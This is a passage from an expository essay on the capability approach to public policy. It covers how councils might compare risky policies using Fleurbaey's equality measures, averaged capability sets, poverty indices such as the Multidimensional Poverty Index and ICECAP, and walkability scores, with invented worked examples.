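| Equal halves | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Alice favoured | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Only Fleurbaey's measure distinguishes opposite fortunes from shared fortunes. The square-root rule also overrides people's preferences when there is no inequality. It gives a guaranteed 0.4 for each person a score of 0.63 and ranks it above the gamble of shared fortunes, although Alice and Bob would both prefer the gamble.

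Fleurbaey proves that three conditions lead to his kind of measure. The council must not prefer an act that turns out worse in every state, must follow people's expected utilities when they all share the same risk, and must follow unanimous preferences when there is no risk. Average utility also meets these conditions, so they permit concern for equality without requiring it.

Suppose one flood will kill exactly one of two people, and another is equally likely to kill both or neither. The expected number of deaths is one for each flood, but Fleurbaey's measure makes it more urgent to prevent the first, because it is certain to leave one person much worse off than the other. Many people would fear the second more. Fleurbaey thinks they are really worrying about the survival of later generations, which the council should count separately. Similarly, if the whole town floods and nobody is left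 to take in neighbours, that harm belongs in the being-vectors.

A more serious drawback is that the council can no longer assess a risk by looking only at the people who take it. Suppose Bob has a utility of 0.5 for certain, and Alice can keep 0.5 or take an even gamble between 1 and 0. Alice is indifferent and Bob is unaffected, but the gamble lowers Fleurbaey's measure from 0.5 to 0.375 because it creates inequality between them. If Bob had 2 instead, the same gamble would leave the measure unchanged, because Alice would be worse off than Bob whether she won or lost.

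Taken literally, this means that the welfare of people who died long ago affects which risks the living should take. Fleurbaey proves that if a council avoids this problem and also respects the wishes of any group that shares a risk equally while everyone else faces none, it must go back to a weighted sum and stop caring about equality. He replies that it is reasonable to avoid risks that could leave future generations worse off than their ancestors, much as sustainability principles recommend. *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (2013) finds one other way to ignore the utilities of the dead, a multiplicative formula that permits inequality aversion only if utilities stay within certain limits.

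For the council, the argument about knowledge is convincing when a policy only moves a known loss from one group to another. It is weaker when people knowingly accept a risk for themselves, and Fleurbaey leaves the question of responsibility for such choices to future work.

### Rice and wine

Fayard and colleagues use a farming example to show the effect of using expected and average sets together. A region has a rainy valley suited to rice and sunny terraces suited to wine, though each crop can also grow on the other terrain with a lower yield. Alice farms all the terraces and Bob the whole valley. The weather is rainy with probability 0.25, sunny with probability 0.25, and normal otherwise. The policy maker can keep this division of land or give each producer half of each terrain.

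Fayard and colleagues present the results as graphs and don't give the yields. They report that equal division improves both producers' expected sets overall, because most of the new points lie above the old ones. The region's average set stays the same in each kind of weather, since the same land is still available for the same crops.

A version with invented yields for one kind of weather shows how this happens. Suppose the whole valley can produce 10 units of rice or 4 of wine, and the terraces 4 of rice or 10 of wine:

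| Producer's plan (rice, wine) | Alice before | Bob before | Either one after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only rice | (4, 0) | (10, 0) | (7, 0) |
| Half of the land for each crop | (2, 5) | (5, 2) | (5, 5) |
| Only wine | (0, 10) | (0, 4) | (0, 7) |

After the division, each producer can grow rice in the valley and wine on the terraces, so mixed harvests are much better. Alice loses only the options with more than about 6.4 units of wine, and Bob loses only those with more than about 6.4 units of rice. The region's potential is unchanged, because the average of their two original sets has the same frontier as the set each now has.

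The gain in this version comes from matching crops to terrain and doesn't depend on the weather. If the mixed harvest improves in every kind of weather, the expected set improves too. Having both terrains should also make each producer's harvests steadier, but the expected set may not show this because it is an average.

Trade would change the comparison. If Alice produced only wine, Bob produced only rice and they exchanged half their output, each would have (5, 5) without any change in who owns the land. Before redistributing land, a policy maker should therefore ask why the producers aren't trading.

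The food supply can also change even when the average frontier doesn't. If Alice wants only rice and Bob only wine, their harvests average (2, 2) before the division and (3.5, 3.5) after it. Fayard and colleagues recommend keeping the dominated members of the average set because people who each choose sensibly for themselves may not produce an efficient result together.

### Grouping citizens

With two acts and two states, describing every household in a town of 10,000 households takes 40,000 capability sets. Fayard and colleagues propose grouping citizens with similar capability sets and describing each group by one frontier. With 20 groups, the council would need only 80 sets. It could read and discuss these, which it could hardly do with 40,000, and it would see differences that a single town-wide figure hides.

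But a group's frontier can hide its unusual members. If a tenth of the households in a group live by the river and get (1, 0) in a flood year, while the rest get about (4.3, 3.3), the group still averages (4, 3).

Households can also have similar sets today for different reasons. One may get its exercise from the park and another from a gym across the bridge, so closing the bridge harms only the second, much as closing the road harmed Alice but not Bob earlier. The council should therefore group households by their sets under every act and in every state, not only by their present sets. It should keep the states separate because Alice and Bob have opposite fortunes in each state but identical expected sets. A group containing both would appear to have (0.5, 0.5) in every state.

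Fayard and colleagues also write about groups with similar values. Grouping by values helps the analyst avoid imposing one idea of a good life on everyone, but it can put someone who likes staying at home together with someone who has given up on going out. The second person's low interest in mobility would then look like a taste that the council should respect. To guard against this, the analyst can check each group for disabled residents, carers and others whose conversion factors differ, and report the group's worst result next to its typical one.

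### Equality, priority and thresholds

Once the council knows each person's result, it still needs a rule for comparing distributions. Assume for now that it can express each person's capability set as a single score, and that it has four plans:

| Plan | Alice | Bob | Carla | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 5 | 3 | 18 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| C | 7 | 5 | 5 | 17 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 3 | 15 |

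Each of four simple rules chooses a different plan, and each requires a different comparison between people:

| Rule | Choice | What the council must compare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest total | A | Sizes of gains and losses |
| Smallest gap | B | Levels, and the sizes of the gaps between them |
| Best result for the worst off | C | Levels |
| Most people with at least 6 | D | Whether each person reaches the same line |

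Equality alone is a poor guide, because it favours plan B although all three people are better off under plan C. Giving priority to the worst off avoids this mistake, but its strict form lets the smallest gain for the worst-off person outweigh any loss to others. A milder version adds up a function of each person's score that rises more slowly at higher scores. The choice of function can change the ranking. The sum of square roots still puts plan A just ahead of plan C, by 7.13 to 7.12, while the sum of logarithms puts plan C ahead. These sums require the council to compare both levels and differences of scores across people, on a scale with a meaningful zero.

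The threshold rule needs the least information. It is easiest to apply when the line describes something concrete, such as being able to reach a clinic within 45 minutes, and poverty measures often use such cut-offs. But like the earlier limit on risk, the rule does not account for how far people fall below the line. Moving from plan C to plan D lifts Bob over the line by one point and lowers Carla by two.

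The council can't entirely avoid comparisons between citizens. Hammond (1976), in *Why ethical measures of inequality need interpersonal comparisons*, notes that without them the only possible social orderings are dictatorial, meaning that they follow one person's preferences whatever everyone else wants. Requiring an improvement for every citizen needs no such comparisons, but it leaves most plans unranked. For instance, it does not rank plan A against plan C.

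### Measuring each person by their own preferences

Calculating the single scores in the table with common weights for health and income would override some people's tastes, and using satisfaction surveys would bring back the problem of adaptation. Fleurbaey developed a family of measures that follow each person's own ranking of being-vectors but still allow comparisons between people. Capéau, De Sadeleer and Maes (2025), in *Identifying the Distribution of Welfare from Discrete Choice*, call them nested opportunity set measures.

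The council first chooses a series of reference sets, each containing the one before, and numbers them by size. A person with the being-vector **b** then gets the score

*W*(**b**) = the largest λ for which the person finds **b** at least as good as everything in the set *B*λ

The reference sets are used only for measurement and needn't resemble anyone's real options. A familiar example uses budget sets at fixed reference prices. A person's score is then the largest budget at those prices that would leave her no better off than she is now.

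Suppose Alice and Bob both have (4, 4) for health and income. With *x* for health and *y* for income, Alice ranks options by 2*x* + *y* and Bob by *x* + 2*y*, so each gives (4, 4) a value of 12. If the reference sets contain everything with 2*x* + *y* ≤ λ, Alice's best value in a set is λ, which reaches 12 when λ = 12, so her score is 12. Bob would take only income and get 2λ, which reaches 12 when λ = 6, so his score is 6.

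| Reference sets | Alice's score | Bob's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2*x* + *y* ≤ λ | 12 | 6 |
| *x* + *y* ≤ λ | 6 | 6 |
| *x* + 2*y* ≤ λ | 6 | 12 |

A person's score rises exactly when she moves to something she prefers, so it always matches her own judgement of her situation. It uses only her ranking of options, so a cheerful temperament doesn't affect it. The comparison between people comes entirely from the reference sets. As the table shows, the choice of these sets can reverse who counts as worse off, and Capéau and colleagues leave it to the ethical judgement of whoever applies the measure.

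The measure can also contradict dominance between people. If Bob's being-vector rises to (5, 5), he has more health and more income than Alice, but with the first reference sets his score is 7.5 and hers is 12. A council that gave priority to the worst off would then help Bob first, which would be hard to justify to Alice, who has less of both. The reference sets in the middle row avoid this reversal here, but the council would have to justify using them too.

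Capéau and colleagues prove that analysts can work out how the scores are distributed in a population from how often people choose each option at different prices, without assuming a particular form for their preferences. The council therefore doesn't need to interview everyone about their tastes. The method suits choices such as whether to work or how to commute, but residents have no comparable record of choosing between levels of health and safety in a flood.

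Risk adds a further problem. In *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022) find a tension between rationality, respect for individual preferences and a principle that limits the information used to measure well-being. The problem therefore arises when the council judges one person's risky prospects, before it compares people.

Like the best-option rule, the measure ignores the options a person doesn't choose. A council that values freedom of choice would have to report each group's capability set as well as these scores.

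## Have capability-based methods been used for real policies?

Governments and researchers use several measures inspired by the capability approach, mainly to track poverty and to compare treatments. All of them simplify the theory, and many record what people have or achieve instead of what they could achieve. No public body appears to have chosen between policies by averaging capability sets over states of the world.

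### The Multidimensional Poverty Index

The best-known measure is the global Multidimensional Poverty Index, which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) and a research group at Oxford have published since 2010. It uses a counting method by Sabina Alkire and the economist James Foster. Analysts check household surveys for ten kinds of deprivation. Health, education and living standards each have a third of the weight, which their indicators share equally. Here are two invented households:

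| Deprivation | Weight | Household 1 | Household 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone is undernourished | 3/18 | | Yes |
| A child has died in the last five years | 3/18 | | |
| Nobody has completed six years of school | 3/18 | Yes | |
| A school-age child is not attending | 3/18 | | |
| Cooks with wood, dung or coal | 1/18 | Yes | Yes |
| Inadequate sanitation | 1/18 | Yes | Yes |
| No safe drinking water nearby | 1/18 | | |
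| No electricity | 1/18 | Yes | |
| Inadequate housing materials | 1/18 | | |
| Few assets, such as a phone or bicycle | 1/18 | | |
| **Total** | | **6/18** | **5/18** |

A household counts as poor if its total is at least 1/3, so the first household is poor and the second is not. If health had half the weight and the other two dimensions a quarter each, the first household's total would fall to 1/4 and the second's would rise to 1/3, so only the second would be poor. The index's designers have tested weights like these and found that most comparisons between countries stay the same, but a change in weights could still make a household lose its place in a programme.

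The index is the share of people who are poor, multiplied by their average total. Suppose four people in a village of ten are poor, with totals of 6/18, 9/18, 9/18 and 12/18. Their average is 1/2, so the index is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the worst-off person gets electricity, the index falls to 0.194, although she is still poor. If the person who gets electricity has a total just below the poverty cut-off, and so is not counted as poor, the index does not change.

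Fixed weights make it possible to compare countries and years, but using them means assuming that undernourishment is exactly as bad as any three deprivations in living standards, for every household in every country. It also means assuming that deprivations don't make one another worse. Lacking both clean water and a toilet adds 2/18 to a household's deprivation score, even if the combination causes far more illness than either problem alone. Anything the index leaves out, such as fear of violence, has a weight of zero, as with any list of dimensions.

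Most of the indicators measure functionings or resources. A family that could afford gas but prefers to cook with wood counts as deprived.

UNDP's *2025 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI)* (2025) reports that the October 2025 edition covers 109 countries. This edition is the first to compare poverty with climate hazards. The University of Oxford's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Index 2025* (2025) reports that 887 million of the 1.1 billion poor people live with hazards such as extreme heat, flooding, drought or air pollution.

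These figures measure exposure, which is only a first step towards accounting for uncertainty. They don't give the probability of a flood or the functionings that people would lose in one. Suppose the second household has a 20% chance each year of a flood that ruins its drinking water. The flood would raise its total to 6/18, so it has a 20% chance each year of becoming poor. A survey in a year without a flood would record the household as not poor, and it would also count as not poor on its average total of 5.2/18.

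Several governments have adopted national multidimensional poverty measures. Mexico has had an official one since 2009, Colombia has set poverty targets with its own index since 2011, and Costa Rica has used one to guide social spending. These measures help governments monitor poverty and direct money towards reducing it, but they don't predict the effects of alternative policies. In India, for example, the share of poor people fell from 55.1% in 2005–06 to 16.4% in 2019–21, according to Vision IAS's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) 2025 Report Released* (2025), but these figures alone can't show which policies caused the fall.

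The World Bank's alternative measure includes income. *April 2026 Update to the Multidimensional Poverty Measure* (Lara Ibarra, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes its three dimensions for 100 economies: education, basic infrastructure, and whether a person lives on less than $3.00 a day at 2021 purchasing power. Each dimension has a third of the weight and the cut-off is again a third, so anyone below the income line counts as poor, however healthy or educated they are. A capability theorist would object that this treats a resource as an end, though low income may also indicate deprivations that the surveys miss.

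### ICECAP and sufficient capability

Health economists usually compare treatments by quality-adjusted life years, which multiply the length of life by a score for health. This method can undervalue treatments and care that mainly help people in other ways, for example by letting them live independently. The health economist Joanna Coast and her colleagues developed the ICECAP questionnaires to measure these benefits.

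*Development of a self-report measure of capability wellbeing for adults* (Al-Janabi, Flynn and Coast, 2012) presents the adult version of ICECAP, which has five questions, on stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. Each has four answers, ranging from being unable to have any of the good to being able to have it in full. Because the answers refer to what people can have, ICECAP comes closer to measuring capabilities than the poverty index does.

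To value the answers, researchers showed members of the British public descriptions of a life, with one level for each attribute, and asked which level was best and which was worst. How often people picked each level as best or worst determines its value. The analyst adds up the five values to get a score from 0 (no capability) to 1 (full capability). The values therefore reflect average public opinion rather than each patient's own priorities. They are not utilities, because nobody had to choose between gambles.

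Mitchell, Roberts, Barton and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing sufficient capability*, propose that health services aim to bring everyone up to an adequate level of capability instead of maximising the total. Researchers often define the adequate level as the second-highest level on all five attributes. They rescale the scores so that this level counts as 1 and anything above it adds nothing.

Suppose the four levels of every attribute are worth 0, 0.10, 0.16 and 0.20. These values are invented, and the sufficient level then scores 5 × 0.16 = 0.8. Two treatments each help one patient for a year:

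| Treatment | Patient's levels before | Patient's levels after | Gain in full capability | Gain in sufficient capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 3 | 0.16 | 0 |

Treatment A produces a greater amount of sufficient capability than treatment B, although B produces more capability in total. Measuring sufficient capability gives credit for helping someone who stays below the threshold, which counting the people above it would not.

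Goranitis, Coast, Day and colleagues (2017), in *Maximizing Health or Sufficient Capability in Economic Evaluation?*, used data from a pilot trial to compare two psychological treatments for drug addiction with usual care. They concluded that judging by health and judging by sufficient capability could lead to opposite recommendations. A pilot trial is too small to settle which treatment is best, but it is enough to show that the choice of rule can matter in practice.

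Analysts usually deal with uncertainty by averaging scores over patients and then testing how much the result depends on uncertain inputs. The sufficient-capability threshold makes this method averse to some risks. If an option brings half of patients to level 4 on everything and the rest to 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, its average full-capability score is 0.81, slightly better than an option that gives every patient 0.80 with certainty. But its average sufficient-capability score is only 0.89, compared with 1 for the certain option.

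The questionnaire covers each attribute separately, so it doesn't show which combinations are in a person's capability set. Suppose an elderly woman can stay independent in her own flat or move in with her daughter and have company, but can't do both. She could truthfully report high levels of both autonomy and attachment, and would then score the same as someone who can have both at once. An extra question about which good things she could have together would help. Adaptation is also a problem, since someone who has been ill for years may report being able to do everything they still think of doing.

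NICE, the agency that assesses treatments for England's health service, prefers a measure of health but has named ICECAP as an option for social care. Dutch guidelines recommend the version for older people in some long-term care. ICECAP is therefore the clearest case of public bodies accepting capability scores as evidence for choosing between options, though they accept a single number for each person rather than a capability set.

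### Poverty profiles designed for a client

Kana Zeumo, Tsoukiàs and Somé (2014), in *A new methodology for multidimensional poverty measurement based on the capability approach*, reject the idea of one set of weights for every purpose. They argue that a poverty measure should help a particular client, such as a government or the World Bank, decide who should get which kind of help. Their method has four steps:

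1. A statistical program groups households that own similar goods and have similar access to services.
2. The client chooses the welfare dimensions and decides which survey answers are satisfactory or unsatisfactory for each.
3. For each group and dimension, the analyst adds up how strongly the satisfactory answers are linked to the group and subtracts the same total for the unsatisfactory ones. Dividing by the largest total for any group gives a score between −1 and 1.
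4. The client sets cut-offs that turn the scores into "good", "average" or "bad".

The strength of the link in the third step is *ρπ* + *λζ*, where *π* is the share of the group that gives the answer, *ζ* is the share of people giving that answer who belong to the group, and *λ* is the group's share of the population. The factor *ρ* is close to 1 when the answer is clearly more common in the group than elsewhere. The analyst then rescales the strengths so that the group's strongest link is 1.

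Kana Zeumo and colleagues illustrate this with 12 invented households. In one group of four, all own a vehicle and three live 15 to 29 minutes from public transport. For that distance, *ρ* is 0.98, *π* is 0.75, *ζ* is 1 and *λ* is 0.33, which gives about 1.07, or 0.85 after rescaling. Adding the strength for owning a vehicle, 0.89, gives a satisfactory total of 1.74 for mobility.

But the example also lists the same distance as unsatisfactory, which brings the unsatisfactory total to 0.90. The group's mobility score is then (1.74 − 0.90) / 1.95 = 0.43, below the cut-off of 0.5 for "average". Four households with vehicles therefore count as having bad mobility. If the distance were listed only as satisfactory, the score would be 0.87, which counts as good, so the client's judgement about a single survey answer can move a group from the bottom class to the top.

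Their larger application uses a 2007 survey of 1,255 households in Burkina Faso, with 48 variables and six dimensions. They place the households in the capital, Ouagadougou, but farmers typify the three poorest groups, which make up about two-thirds of the sample, so it may extend beyond the city. The program finds eight groups. These are the three poorest and the best-off:

| Group | Share of households | Housing | Mobility | Nutrition | Water and sanitation | Health | Education | Sum |
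| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 16.4% | −0.89 | −0.73 | −0.11 | −0.72 | −0.06 | −0.44 | −2.95 |
| 2 | 27.2% | −0.78 | −0.43 | −0.06 | −0.82 | −0.36 | −0.41 | −2.86 |
| 3 | 22.4% | −0.35 | 0.29 | 0.29 | −0.34 | 0.10 | −0.13 | −0.14 |
| 7 | 2.8% | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 5.59 |

Kana Zeumo and colleagues add up the six scores and give group 4 the highest priority. Group 4 leads group 2 by only 0.09, and group 2 does much worse on health. Group 2 would come first if health had more than 1.3 times the weight of each other dimension. The profiles are more informative than the ranking because they suggest starting with housing in group 4 and with water and sanitation in group 2.

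The cut-offs have larger consequences. Group 3 scores 0.29 for mobility and nutrition and counts as average on both, so the cut-off must be lower than the 0.5 used in the small example. Kana Zeumo and colleagues conclude that this group doesn't need the mobility and nutrition programmes or support for small loans. With a cut-off of 0.5, the group would count as bad on all six dimensions, and more than a fifth of the households would become eligible for the mobility and nutrition programmes.

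The method then gives each group a capability set, which contains every combination of levels no better than the group's own. Six dimensions with three levels each allow 729 combinations. Group 7 can reach all of them, group 3 can reach four, and groups 2 and 4 can reach only one. Even in group 7, a single combination dominates all the others, so households face no trade-offs and can only choose whether to do worse than they could.

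Income could give households a real choice, because they can spend it on any dimension. Kana Zeumo and colleagues raise one group's nutrition from average to good because of its higher income, 90,000 to 110,000 CFA francs a month (about €137 to €168), and so decide how the households spend their money. If a household could afford better food or better transport but not both, the analyst could include both combinations, and the frontier would have two points.

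The result is closer to a profile of living conditions than to a measure of capability. Kana Zeumo and colleagues assume that households with the same goods can do the same things with them, although a disabled resident may get little use from a motorbike. The profile describes conditions in 2007 and doesn't include different states of the world. Predictions about policies are left to later work. The researchers chose the six dimensions themselves for illustration, so the study doesn't show how the method works with a real client.

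### Walkable streets

Urban planners have come closer to measuring options directly. *Evaluating walkability* (Blečić, Cecchini, Congiu and colleagues, 2015) scores a place by where a person could walk from there and how pleasant and safe the routes would be, using Alghero in Sardinia as an example. A plain street near shops and a park can score higher than a beautiful one that leads nowhere useful. The score measures capability because it is the same for a resident who never walks as for a neighbour who walks every day.

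Planners can compare designs by changing a crossing or a pavement in the model and recalculating the scores. To include uncertainty, they would have to repeat the calculation for each state, for example with the riverside path open and with it flooded.

The weights still matter, because a steep but quiet street may suit a runner but not someone with a pushchair. In *Mapping walkability* (2020), Fancello, Congiu and Tsoukiàs criticise the common practice of adding up street features to make one supposedly objective map. They argue that walkability depends on the values of the people who walk. A council that took this approach would make several maps. These would show who gains from a new pavement, but the best place to build first might differ from map to map.

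Planners also need to find out what those values are. In *Learning urban capabilities from behaviours*, Fancello and Tsoukiàs (2021) try to infer them from how visitors use a city. This avoids asking people for abstract weights, but behaviour reveals preferences only among the options people had. Wheelchair users may never visit a viewpoint at the top of some steps even if they care about the view.

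### Why nobody seems to have averaged capability sets

Fayard and colleagues wrote in 2021 that no empirical work really fitted the capability framework. Their later papers on averaging sets use invented examples. Fayard describes the subject of his doctoral research as modelling collective threats, to help with public policy. Fayard and colleagues cite his 2024 thesis at the Université Paris Dauphine as a case in which a dataset lists the combinations of functionings that a person can realistically achieve. Such a list could fill one cell of the council's table, but the council would still need a list for each combination of act and state. The French project CARE, on risk and resilience, doesn't seem to have published a comparison of policies by averaged sets either. Murphy and Gardoni's framework for natural hazards combines probabilities with capabilities, but it uses thresholds instead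 of averaging sets.

Lack of data is probably the largest obstacle. A household survey covers only the policy in force and the state that has occurred. Surveys before and after a flood would show how options change, but only under the act that the council took. For the other acts, the council would have to rely on models and on evidence from similar towns. The poverty index avoids this problem because it describes the present. ICECAP trials avoid it by giving different treatments to comparable patients, but a council can't easily run such a trial with a flood wall.

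Computation is a smaller obstacle if the council accepts rough levels. With eight groups, two acts and two states, it needs 32 sets. If it uses the six dimensions and three levels from Burkina Faso, each set has at most 729 combinations, and a computer can list them all almost instantly. Detailed scales, many dimensions or hundreds of states would make computation difficult again, as in the integer programme.

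Rough levels can't be averaged, since a "good" year and a "bad" year aren't equivalent to two "average" ones. But calculating attainment probabilities requires only the order of the levels. Suppose floods have a probability of 0.2 and would cut group 3's mobility from average to bad under the park plan but not with the wall. The group could reach average mobility and nutrition together with a probability of 0.8 under the park plan and 1 with the wall. To calculate these probabilities, the council needs only a survey, a flood forecast and an estimate of which roads would close.

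The institutional demand for a single figure is an obstacle that better data would not remove. Fayard and colleagues cite official guides to cost-benefit analysis from the British Treasury, the European Commission and the World Bank, and observe that many public investments must go through such an analysis to be acceptable. A council that submitted two overlapping frontiers would lack the total that the procedure requires. It would also find its decision harder to explain to voters, since neither frontier gives a winner.

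The poverty index offers a practical compromise, because its publishers report both an overall number and a breakdown by indicator and region. A council could submit the cost-benefit total that the rules require and a table showing the probability that each group of residents can reach the town's thresholds under each act.
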